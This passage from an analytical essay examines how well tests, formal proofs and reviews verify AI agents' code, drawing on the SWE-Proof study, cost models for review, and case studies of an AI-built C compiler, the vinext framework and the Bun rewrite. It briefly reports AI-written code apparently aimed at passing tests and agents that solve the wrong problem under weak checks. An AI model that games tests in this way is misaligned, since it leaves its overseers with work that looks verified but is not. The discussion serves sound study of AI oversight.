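A property-based test replaces the expected answer for one input with a rule for many. The developer states the rule and the range of inputs, and a tool generates the examples. With the Python library Hypothesis, a test of the discount function might look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 10000), st.integers(0, 200))
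def test_price_stays_in_range(price, percent):
    assert 0 <= discounted(price, percent) <= price
```

The tool would find the negative prices almost immediately, then look for a simpler failing case, such as a price of 1 dollar and a discount of 101%. The method works well for finding faults that depend on combinations nobody thought to try. A generator that blanked out random cells in seaborn's data would soon have produced the patterns of missing values that the developer's test didn't include.

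Running the examples takes little effort, but somebody has to find rules that are both true and strict enough to catch faulty code. A function that ignores the discount and always returns the full price passes the test above. Whoever wrote the rule had also already realised that a price should not fall below zero, which the original suite did not check.

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference in behaviour, so it needs no rule for what the correct output is. This works well for refactoring, where the new version should behave like the old one. For bug fixes, researchers usually compare a patch with the human fix. Wu and colleagues report that one set of test generators exposed 274 of 381 Java patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, while another tool, with different settings, exposed 143. A patch can therefore be wrong even when a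 search finds no difference.

The PatchDiff study showed that a patch can behave differently from the human fix without being wrong. A team with an open bug report has no human fix to compare against yet. It can compare patches from two agents, but both may contain the same mistake.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools check code against general rules without running it, so nobody has to supply inputs or expected answers. In the scheduling library that still used `xrange` under Python 3, such a tool could have reported that the name does not exist, even on lines that no test ran. More elaborate tools follow data through a program. They can trace a file name from an uploaded archive to the instruction that writes the file, and warn the developer if nothing checks the name on the way.

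Running these tools usually takes little computing power, but sorting through their false alarms takes more effort. No tool can determine correctly, for every possible program, whether a given kind of misbehaviour can occur, so each one misses some faults, raises some false alarms, or both. General rules also don't include the shop's requirements, so they can't show whether `total > 50` or `total >= 50` is correct, since both are valid Python. A tool that looks for a check on file names may also accept one that doesn't stop the attack.

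### Formal proof and the Matplotlib example

Formal verification starts from a specification in a mathematical language. For the delivery function, the specification could require a charge of 0 for every total of at least 50 dollars and 5 for every smaller total. A proof shows that the program meets the specification for every total, and a proof checker confirms each step. The original function, which used `>`, breaks the rule at exactly 50, so no valid proof of it exists, whether or not anyone thinks to test 50.

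Most earlier work of this kind used small exercises that came with a specification. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (September 2026) used AI agents to write specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents worked in three verification languages: Nagini, which is an annotated form of Python, the proof assistant Lean, and Velvet, which works inside Lean. They modelled only the functions that matter to each fix, usually one or two, instead of the whole project.

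One task comes from Matplotlib. A user reported that a certain style of histogram did not fit inside its plot. Matplotlib was calculating the limits of the plot from a simplified outline with some points missing, so it cut off parts of the shape. The Lean version of the task has five parts:

1. *The specification* requires the smallest box that holds the whole shape. Every point must lie inside the box, and each of the four sides must touch at least one point. If there are no points, there is no box.
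2. *An axiom* describes an existing Matplotlib function that the fix calls. It states that, with simplification switched off, the function returns all the shape's points in order.
3. *The implementation* is the fix, rewritten in Lean. It starts with a box around the first point and widens it whenever another point lies outside.
4. *The proof* shows that this loop meets the specification for every possible list of points.
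5. *The buggy version*, also rewritten in Lean, must fail to meet the same specification.

Suppose the shape has the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 3). The correct box is 2 wide and 5 high. If simplification drops the middle point, the box is only 3 high and cuts off the peak, which breaks the first requirement. The second requirement rules out needlessly large boxes, since a box a million units wide would also contain every point.

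An axiom is something the proof assumes. The fix relies on existing code, which relies on other code, and proving all of it would take far more work than proving the fix. Ma and colleagues therefore assume only what each proof needs, and never anything about code that the fix changes, since that could amount to assuming what they are trying to prove. They needed no axioms in any of the three languages for 350 of the 500 tasks.

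The agents that wrote the specifications could see the human fix and the hidden tests. Other agents, without access to the fix, then looked for wrong programs that each specification would accept and for correct programs, written differently from the reference, that it would reject. If they found one, the task went back for revision. The verifiers correctly classify all 16,118 programs kept from this process, which is expected because the benchmark excluded any task with a misclassified program.

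### Three boundaries of the guarantee

Ma and colleagues claim that if an implementation meets the specification, an equivalent Python patch will resolve the issue. They state that this claim is unproven, because it depends on three links that no proof covers.

The user complained about a histogram that did not fit. Somebody has to judge whether the specification, the smallest box around every point, is what the user needed. Attacks by other agents test this judgment but can't settle it.

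The proof takes as an axiom that Matplotlib's function keeps every point when simplification is off. If the function dropped points anyway, the plot would be cut off even though the proof was valid. The researchers ran the real functions behind their axioms on millions of inputs and found no violations.

The proof concerns a loop in Lean, but Matplotlib runs Python. For example, the Lean version uses exact fractions for coordinates, while Python normally uses rounded numbers, which include a special value for missing data. To check that the models match the repaired code, Ma and colleagues compared them on 129.8 million generated inputs across the 500 tasks and found no disagreement. For Lean and Velvet, the comparison used an agent's translation of the model into Python, which they consider the weakest part of the guarantee.

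The proof covers every input in the model of the software, but the evidence that the model matches the real software comes from large-scale differential testing and the judgment of language models. The proof checker can also have faults. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a July update fixed an error in its kernel, the core that checks proofs. A malicious program could have used the error to get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one.

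### What a correct specification was worth

Claude Opus 4.8 first attempted the ordinary tasks and passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. Language-model auditors then searched each passing patch for behaviour that was wrong where the human fix was right. After the audit, only 58.2% of tasks still had an acceptable patch. About 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%, failed the audit. Ma and colleagues report this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks.

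This result is somewhat doubtful because the main table gives the audit's outcome, but one appendix states that nobody had yet run the audit on these patches. A related experiment supports a figure of that size. When the agent wrote requirements in structured English before its patch, the auditors found confirmed errors in 122 of 421 passing patches (29%).

The researchers then varied what they gave the agent:

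| What the agent received or had to write | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% (search for errors) |
| The issue, plus an instruction to write and verify its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof and judges) |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% | not applicable |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof and judges) |
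| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (search for errors) |

When given a correct formal specification, the agent passed the tests on an average of 95.1% of tasks, about 10 percentage points more than without one. Knowing where to make the change accounts for roughly 3 of those points, and most of the rest must come from knowing what the change should do.

The English specifications led to even more passes, so the gain doesn't depend on formal language. Not all of the gain reflects better programming, because the people who wrote the specifications had seen the hidden tests and could include requirements missing from the issue. In one scikit-learn task, the test requires the first threshold in a list to be infinite, while the issue proposes capping thresholds at 1. A specification that agreed with the test had to mention infinity, a requirement the agent could not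 have found in the issue.

Ma and colleagues used different stricter checks for English and formal specifications. With English ones, auditors searched each Python patch for errors, and the share of acceptable patches fell from 97.8% to 80.0%. With formal ones, the agent had to prove a separate implementation correct, and three language-model judges decided whether the patch matched it. The judges accepted more than 99% of the cases they saw, and the share of acceptable patches hardly fell. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap left by tests. Formal specifications may well have prevented errors, but to measure how many, the researchers would have to run the same search on both groups.

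### When the agent writes the specification

An agent that wrote its own specification first did no better than one that wrote the patch directly. In a separate experiment, the agent wrote only specifications, and on average just 56% passed an audit by language models. The specifications that failed were usually right about the functions they described but left out others that the issue required. In the shop, this would be like specifying the discount on the product page but not at the checkout, so that a program could meet the specification and still charge the wrong amount.

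A proof based on the agent's own specification has the same weakness as tests the agent writes itself. An agent that misreads "from 50 dollars" can write that misreading into the specification and then prove that its delivery function meets the specification for every possible order.

Auditing these specifications may still be worthwhile. In the Nagini experiments where the agent wrote both a specification and a patch, the patch failed the hidden tests 22.3% of the time when the specification had failed its audit, but only 2.1% of the time when the specification had passed. The auditors had not seen the patches. Task difficulty could explain part of the difference, since hard tasks lead to both bad specifications and bad patches. More than half of the successful patches also came with a specification that failed its audit, so a failed audit is a reason to examine the patch more closely but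 not to reject it.

The benefit of supplying a formal specification disappeared on larger tasks. On 242 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the agent passed 61.2% with the issue alone, 55.8–59.9% with a correct formal specification, and about 50% when it had to write its own. Ma and colleagues suggest that specifying the central behaviour drew the agent's attention away from the rest of a large change. Structured English, which can easily include side conditions, raised the rate to 73.1%.

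For 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers could not build a useful specification in any of the three languages. Most of these tasks only renamed or moved code, so the program computed the same values before and after the change. A specification of those values gives the same result for both versions, just as it would for six copies of the discount formula and one shared function.

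### Whether verification has become cheap

In mathematics too, checking a proof has become much easier than checking that it proves the intended statement. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers in Lean. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post from a project that promotes Lean among mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. An expert can usually compare the statements, but some depend on thousands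 of lines of definitions. About 5,600 lines determine the meaning of the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem that the company Axiom has formalized. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful.

Formal proofs themselves now take far less time to produce. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalizing a 166-page OpenAI paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalize as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but even a tenth of it would be 13,280 hours.

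In SWE-Proof, a successful check of a specification took about 14 seconds on average. Checking all the specifications, including those for SWE-Bench Pro, took 8.4 hours of computing, and running the programs designed to expose their weaknesses took 87 hours. The median human fix in SWE-bench Verified changes seven lines, while the median file containing the specification, implementation and proof has 100 to 151 lines, depending on the language. Ma and colleagues could inspect only some of this material by hand. They also started from a known correct fix, which a team with a new request does not have.

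Checking a proof now takes little effort, but verifying most software still takes a lot. Much of the work has shifted to writing the specification and, above all, making sure it leaves out nothing important. That work can still be worthwhile when a requirement is short, important and unlikely to change. For example, "No upload may write a file outside this folder" is one sentence, and a proof could cover every archive an attacker might build, provided its assumptions about the server are right. The requirement would still apply after an agent had rewritten the importer ten times. With an ordinary feature request, most of the work is finding out what the owner wants, such as whether an order of exactly 50 dollars should get free delivery, and a proof checker can't determine that.

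## What undetected defects do to the decision to delegate

Few teams will write a formal specification for an ordinary feature, so when an agent's patch passes the tests, they must either merge it immediately or have someone review it first. The right choice depends on how often passing patches are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does.

### When review is worth paying for

Let V be the value of a finished piece of work, g the cost of having an agent produce it, and t the cost of running the tests. Let d be the residual defect rate, the share of accepted patches that still contain a defect that matters. L is the average loss from such a patch, including any part of V that the defect destroys. If a team merges whatever passes, each accepted patch is worth on average

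V − g − t − dL

Suppose a new feature is worth $600 to the shop, and the agent and the tests cost $6 between them. Take d as 17%, the figure for an agent that gets 60% of its patches right and a suite that misses 30% of the wrong ones. If a defect costs $500, the expected loss is $85 and the shop comes out $509 ahead. If a defect costs $5,000, the expected loss is $850, and the shop loses $256 on an average patch that passed every test. (These amounts, and the others in the shop examples below, are illustrative.)

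Now suppose a reviewer charges h and finds a share c of the defects before release. The review saves cdL on average, so it pays when L is greater than h/(cd). With h at $100 and c at 0.6, the thresholds are:

| Share of passing patches that are wrong (d) | Review pays if a defect costs more than | Merging on tests alone loses money above | Even reviewed work loses money above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | $980 | $3,500 | $7,300 |
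| 13% | $1,300 | $4,600 | $9,500 |
| 3% | $5,600 | $19,800 | $41,000 |

If an agent is right 90% of the time and the tests still catch the same share of its mistakes, 3% of its patches that pass are wrong. The share is about 13% for an agent that is right 88% of the time but has improved only by no longer making mistakes the tests already caught. All of its wrong patches pass, and they make up 12% of its patches. The tests also reject 5% of its correct patches, which raises the wrong share among those that pass. The two agents are right almost equally often, but the loss from a wrong patch at which their work needs a reviewer differs by a factor of four.

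In practice, d is the hardest input to estimate. Yu and colleagues ran two sets of stronger tests on the same patches; one rejected 1% of them and the other 20%. Using those rates as d gives review thresholds of about $16,700 and $830, respectively.

### Rare, late and irreversible losses

L is an average, and a few expensive defects can account for most of it. Suppose 99 defects in 100 cost $200 each and the other costs $500,000. The average is about $5,200. A team that has dealt with 50 defects has a 60% chance of never having met the expensive kind, in which case it would estimate L at $200 and see no reason to review anything.

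An ordinary defect can also become expensive if it goes unnoticed. A pricing error that loses the shop $50 a day costs $50 if a clerk notices it the next morning and $9,000 if nobody notices for six months. With d at 17%, the total cost passes the $980 threshold after 20 days. Defects also accumulate when they are discovered late. If the shop merges ten patches a day and a typical defect takes three months to be noticed, about 150 defects will be live by the time the reports start coming in.

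Some losses can't be undone. A team can restore the previous version of its code in minutes, but it can't take back passwords that somebody has copied. Many teams release a change to a small share of customers first and watch for trouble. This works well for catching a wrong price, which customers complain about on the first day, but it is unlikely to catch the flaw in the shop's archive importer, which causes no trouble until somebody attacks it.

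Users may have very little time to update after a flaw becomes public. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, describes a flaw he found in React, a widely used library for building websites, that received the maximum severity score of 10. React's developers published a fix on 3 December 2025, and a working public attack was circulating about 30 hours later. Restoring an older version would not have protected a site that hadn't updated by then, because the older version also had the flaw.

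### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini and colleagues build similar reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Every task in it has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

cost to verify = wage × feedback latency / experience

Feedback latency is the time it takes to learn the true outcome, which can be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. The whole wait adds to the cost of verification, even if the checking itself takes an hour, because somebody is liable for the result until then. An experienced person can shorten the wait by foreseeing problems, but experts' wages may rise faster than their speed, which would make verification more expensive as the work gets more advanced.

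Agents take over a task when the cost to automate it is below the human wage. People can afford to verify it when the cost is below a verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay for the check. Together the two limits give four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

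The verifiable share is the part of the agents' work that falls in the safe zone. The rest doesn't stop, because it is still cheap to produce. Catalini and colleagues write the resulting drain on the economy as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of agent work

where alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how well the agents' aims match what people want. If agents do 1,000 units of work, 70% of it verifiable, and alignment is 0.9, the drain is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 30 units. They call the unverified work latent debt. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Catalini compares it to "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes" that will eventually come due.

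Catalini and colleagues count automatic checks, such as passing a unit test, as part of doing the work. Verification is whatever checking is left over. In the notation above, t belongs with g, and their cost to verify corresponds to h. A faster test suite therefore lowers the cost of doing the work but not the cost to verify it, so having a test suite does not by itself put software in the safe zone.

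They also distinguish easy verification from shaky verification. Verification is easy when checking an answer takes much less effort than understanding how somebody reached it, as with a mathematical proof. It is shaky when people can produce something long before they can tell whether it is safe, and their examples are thalidomide and the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crash. They don't place test-checked software in either category in that passage, and it seems to belong partly to each. If the discount function returns 170 for a 10% discount on 200, a test shows the error within a second. If the archive importer lets an attacker write over the website, the tests also finish within a second, but the flaw may go undiscovered for years. Some defects take much longer to surface than others, so one program can be easy to verify in some respects and shaky in others.

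The model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate its quantities for software. Their equations also treat unverified agent work as adding nothing to useful output, but 83% of the shop's unreviewed patches would be correct, and merging them makes money as long as defects cost little. "Runaway risk" is too strong a term for small, reversible mistakes.

The model is more persuasive about who bears the loss. Suppose a data leak does $5,000 of harm, $4,500 of it to customers who never get compensation. The owner loses only $500, well under the $980 threshold, so she skips the $100 review, even though it would have prevented $510 of harm on average. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy unless liability rules or insurance make firms bear more of the loss, which would make them willing to spend more on checking.

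They also warn against having AI verify AI, because the checker may share the author's blind spots. Under the decision rule, even a weak AI review can be worth buying, but overrating it is dangerous. Suppose an AI review costs $2 and catches only 10% of the defects. With d at 17%, it is worth buying whenever a defect costs more than about $120. But if the owner believes it catches 60%, she will think d has fallen to 6.8% and pay for a human reviewer only when a defect costs more than about $2,450. The true threshold after the AI review is about $1,090, so for any loss between the two she skips a human review she needed.

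### A compiler with a 99% pass rate

Delegating work to AI on the basis of tests alone is most likely to succeed where a large, mature test suite already exists. C compilers are a good example, because programmers have been collecting tests for them for decades. But a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one, and according to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), such errors can go unnoticed until the compiled program fails in use.

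In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he tried.

Nobody supervised the agents as they wrote, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of their environment. He found that the check has to be "nearly perfect", or the agents solve the wrong problem. The Linux kernel was especially difficult, because a kernel's failure to start doesn't reveal which of its many files the compiler got wrong. Carlini therefore compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remainder with the new one. If the kernel then worked, the new compiler's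 mistake was in the files that GCC had compiled this time.

Regehr (2026) cites an early trial in which a compiler that passed 99% of its tests got 14 of 101 random C programs from one tool wrong and 5 of 101 from another. His group built both tools, which generate the programs and check whether the compiled versions behave correctly. He then ran the second tool himself, had software cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler made no further errors on about 200,000 new programs from each tool.

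Since these programs are random, the 3/n rule applies. It puts the remaining failure rate below about 1 in 67,000 for programs like those each tool generates. Regehr is sure there are more bugs outside the tools' range, and he didn't try to judge whether the fixes were good code.

The repairs are also evidence against a pessimistic view of the compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed its code and called it real progress, but he thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests and expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. It did at first, but Regehr points out that the design could have been beyond repair and evidently wasn't, since 11 fixes were enough for the programs he tried.

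The 99% pass rate was a poor guide to the compiler's reliability. Better checking took little effort, but it relied on tools that Regehr's group had spent years building and on trustworthy compilers to compare against. Carlini did not offer the compiler as a replacement for a real one. He warned that with autonomous systems it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

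### A web framework rebuilt in a week

The second project had real users within days. Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted a version that would run more easily on its own servers. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes directing Claude to write one, called vinext, for about $1,100. He thinks the project was unusually well suited to AI because Next.js has thorough documentation and thousands of tests, some of which he copied over. Vinext's finished suite had more than 1,700 ordinary tests and 380 that used a browser.

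Faulkner came close to delegating on tests alone. The AI wrote the code and the tests, and if the tests passed, he merged the change. Other agents reviewed the pull requests. But he planned the architecture himself and regularly had to correct the AI when it confidently wrote something that didn't match Next.js. He called the result experimental and advised caution, but also reported that CIO.gov, a US government site then in beta, was already running it.

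Within days, the security firm Hacktron ran its own AI tool on the code overnight. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the tool flagged 45 problems and that a researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand, many with the same underlying cause. Four were critical. Hacktron sells this kind of audit, but it published the details of the main flaws, and its findings have some outside confirmation. The chief executive of Vercel, the company behind Next.js, posting as rauchg, announced that his own team had confirmed seven vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, so it also had a motive to report flaws. Cloudflare fixed them.

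Two of these defects show how such a large test suite could miss so much. A web server handles many visitors at once and has to keep their data separate. On Cloudflare's platform, vinext stored the data for every request in one shared place, so a visitor could receive someone else's session cookie, the token that proves who is logged in. Every test passed because the tests sent only one request at a time.

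The other flaw involved stored responses, which a framework reuses to save time. Next.js doesn't share a stored response between users if the request contains login details. That rule grew out of problems on live websites and, according to Hacktron, is in neither the documentation nor the tests. The AI reproduced the documented behaviour, so vinext served the first user's private profile to everyone who requested their own.

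The review agents seem to have missed these flaws as well, which fits the warning about AI checking AI. But Hacktron's tool was also an AI, and it found them in one night. It may have done better because Hacktron told it which attacks to look for. A person still had to work out which of the tool's 45 reports were real and which mattered. Hacktron argues that securing a project like this takes at least as much computing as writing it. If so, the $1,100 was only part of what a secure version would cost.

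### The case for delegating anyway

People also write defective code. Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs from three years of random testing in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from valid programs. But those compilers were much better than Claude's. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found mistakes in GCC as basic as those in Claude's compiler. Most of the GCC bugs were in the code that makes programs run faster, which is much harder to get right.

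Website owners who chose Next.js, the human-written framework, also got software with serious flaws. In May 2026 Vercel released fixes for 13 security problems in it, some of which let visitors get past login checks. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the latest version of vinext had none of the flaws disclosed that day, partly because it lacked some of the features involved. This doesn't show that vinext is safer, because a new program can easily avoid an old program's bugs while having its own, and far more people have searched Next.js for flaws.

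The fair comparison is therefore with the person who would otherwise do the work. If an engineer charges w and leaves defects in a share e of her accepted patches, the agent is the better choice when

w − g > (d − e)L

The cost of the tests cancels out because the engineer and the agent would both run them. Suppose she charges $400, the agent costs $5, d is 17% and e is 10%. The agent is the better choice unless a defect costs more than about $5,600. If the engineer makes as many mistakes as the agent, the agent is the better choice whatever a defect costs. Nobody has a good figure for e, but it is unlikely to be zero, since maintainers in the blind review turned down about a third of the human patches, though not always because of a defect.

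The strongest example for delegation is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs with more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it suffered from a stream of memory errors despite round-the-clock random testing. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with Sumner monitoring it, did it in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

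Bun's existing tests contained about a million assertions and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, but Sumner did not rely on them alone. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the code and looking for reasons it was wrong. One caught a bug that would have freed the same memory twice, in code that compiled without errors. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output, and when he found a mistake he changed the instructions that had produced it.

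The new version reached users in Bun 1.4. Prisma, a software company, ran the rewrite on its own service and found that it behaved better than the previous stable release, though parts of the code still needed auditing. The port also left notes in the code about unresolved issues. *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026), a pull request that Sumner opened three weeks later, deals with 2,327 of them. Some were out of date, while others marked unverified work or small but real bugs.

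Bun shows that delegation on a very large scale can work well, but it had two layers of review on top of the tests. Like the compiler and vinext, it also had an older program to imitate, so most questions already had a right answer to compare with. An owner who wants a feature that has never existed can't check it that way.

Two other arguments for delegation concern L and d. Many defects in ordinary software are visible and reversible, and an agent can often repair them for a few dollars. In the shop's case, a review isn't worth $100 if a defect would cost less than $980, even if 17% of passing patches are wrong. Defects in much everyday work, such as internal reports and page layouts, probably cost less than that.

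Better models should also lower d, and at 3% the owner needs review only where a defect would cost more than $5,600. The gain is smaller if the remaining mistakes are the kind that tests miss, and reviewers may find those harder to catch as well. Total defects can also rise while d falls, if the team merges more patches. A team that merges 100 patches with d at 17% lets in 17 defects. If a better agent lowers d to 3% and the team merges 1,000, it lets in 30.

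### Capability and safe delegation

Weak tests undermine the claim that people can safely leave AI to work alone much more than the claim that AI is good at programming. A model can learn from a test suite only if good attempts pass more often than bad ones, but the suite can still give the wrong result for many of them. In Zhang's small experiment, training on weak tests barely hurt the models' performance. Verifier's law, the idea that AI will master whatever is easy to check, could therefore hold for programming even with today's test suites.

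A demonstration of ability doesn't need to be free of defects. A compiler that can build the Linux kernel is evidence of great skill, even with 14 failures in 101 programs. Someone deciding whether to use that compiler for a bank's software needs to know about those failures, which the kernel build and the 99% pass rate would not have revealed. A high average is enough to show capability, but the bank also needs to know how much harm the failures would do and whether anybody would notice them in time.

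Even so, software may be safer to delegate than work that has no tests. In the shop example, 40% of the agent's patches were wrong before testing, as were 17% of those that passed. An agent that drafts contracts might also get 40% wrong, with no quick check to remove the worst of them. If each defect caused the same loss, the code would be safer to delegate.

That advantage can disappear if people review the contracts but not the code. A lawyer who catches 60% of the faulty contracts, and has them corrected, reduces the share with a defect from 40% to 16%. In the shop that merges every patch that passes the tests, 17% of merged patches still have a defect. If the owner also pays for an equally effective review, that share falls to about 7%, but each patch costs her $100 more and has to wait for the reviewer.
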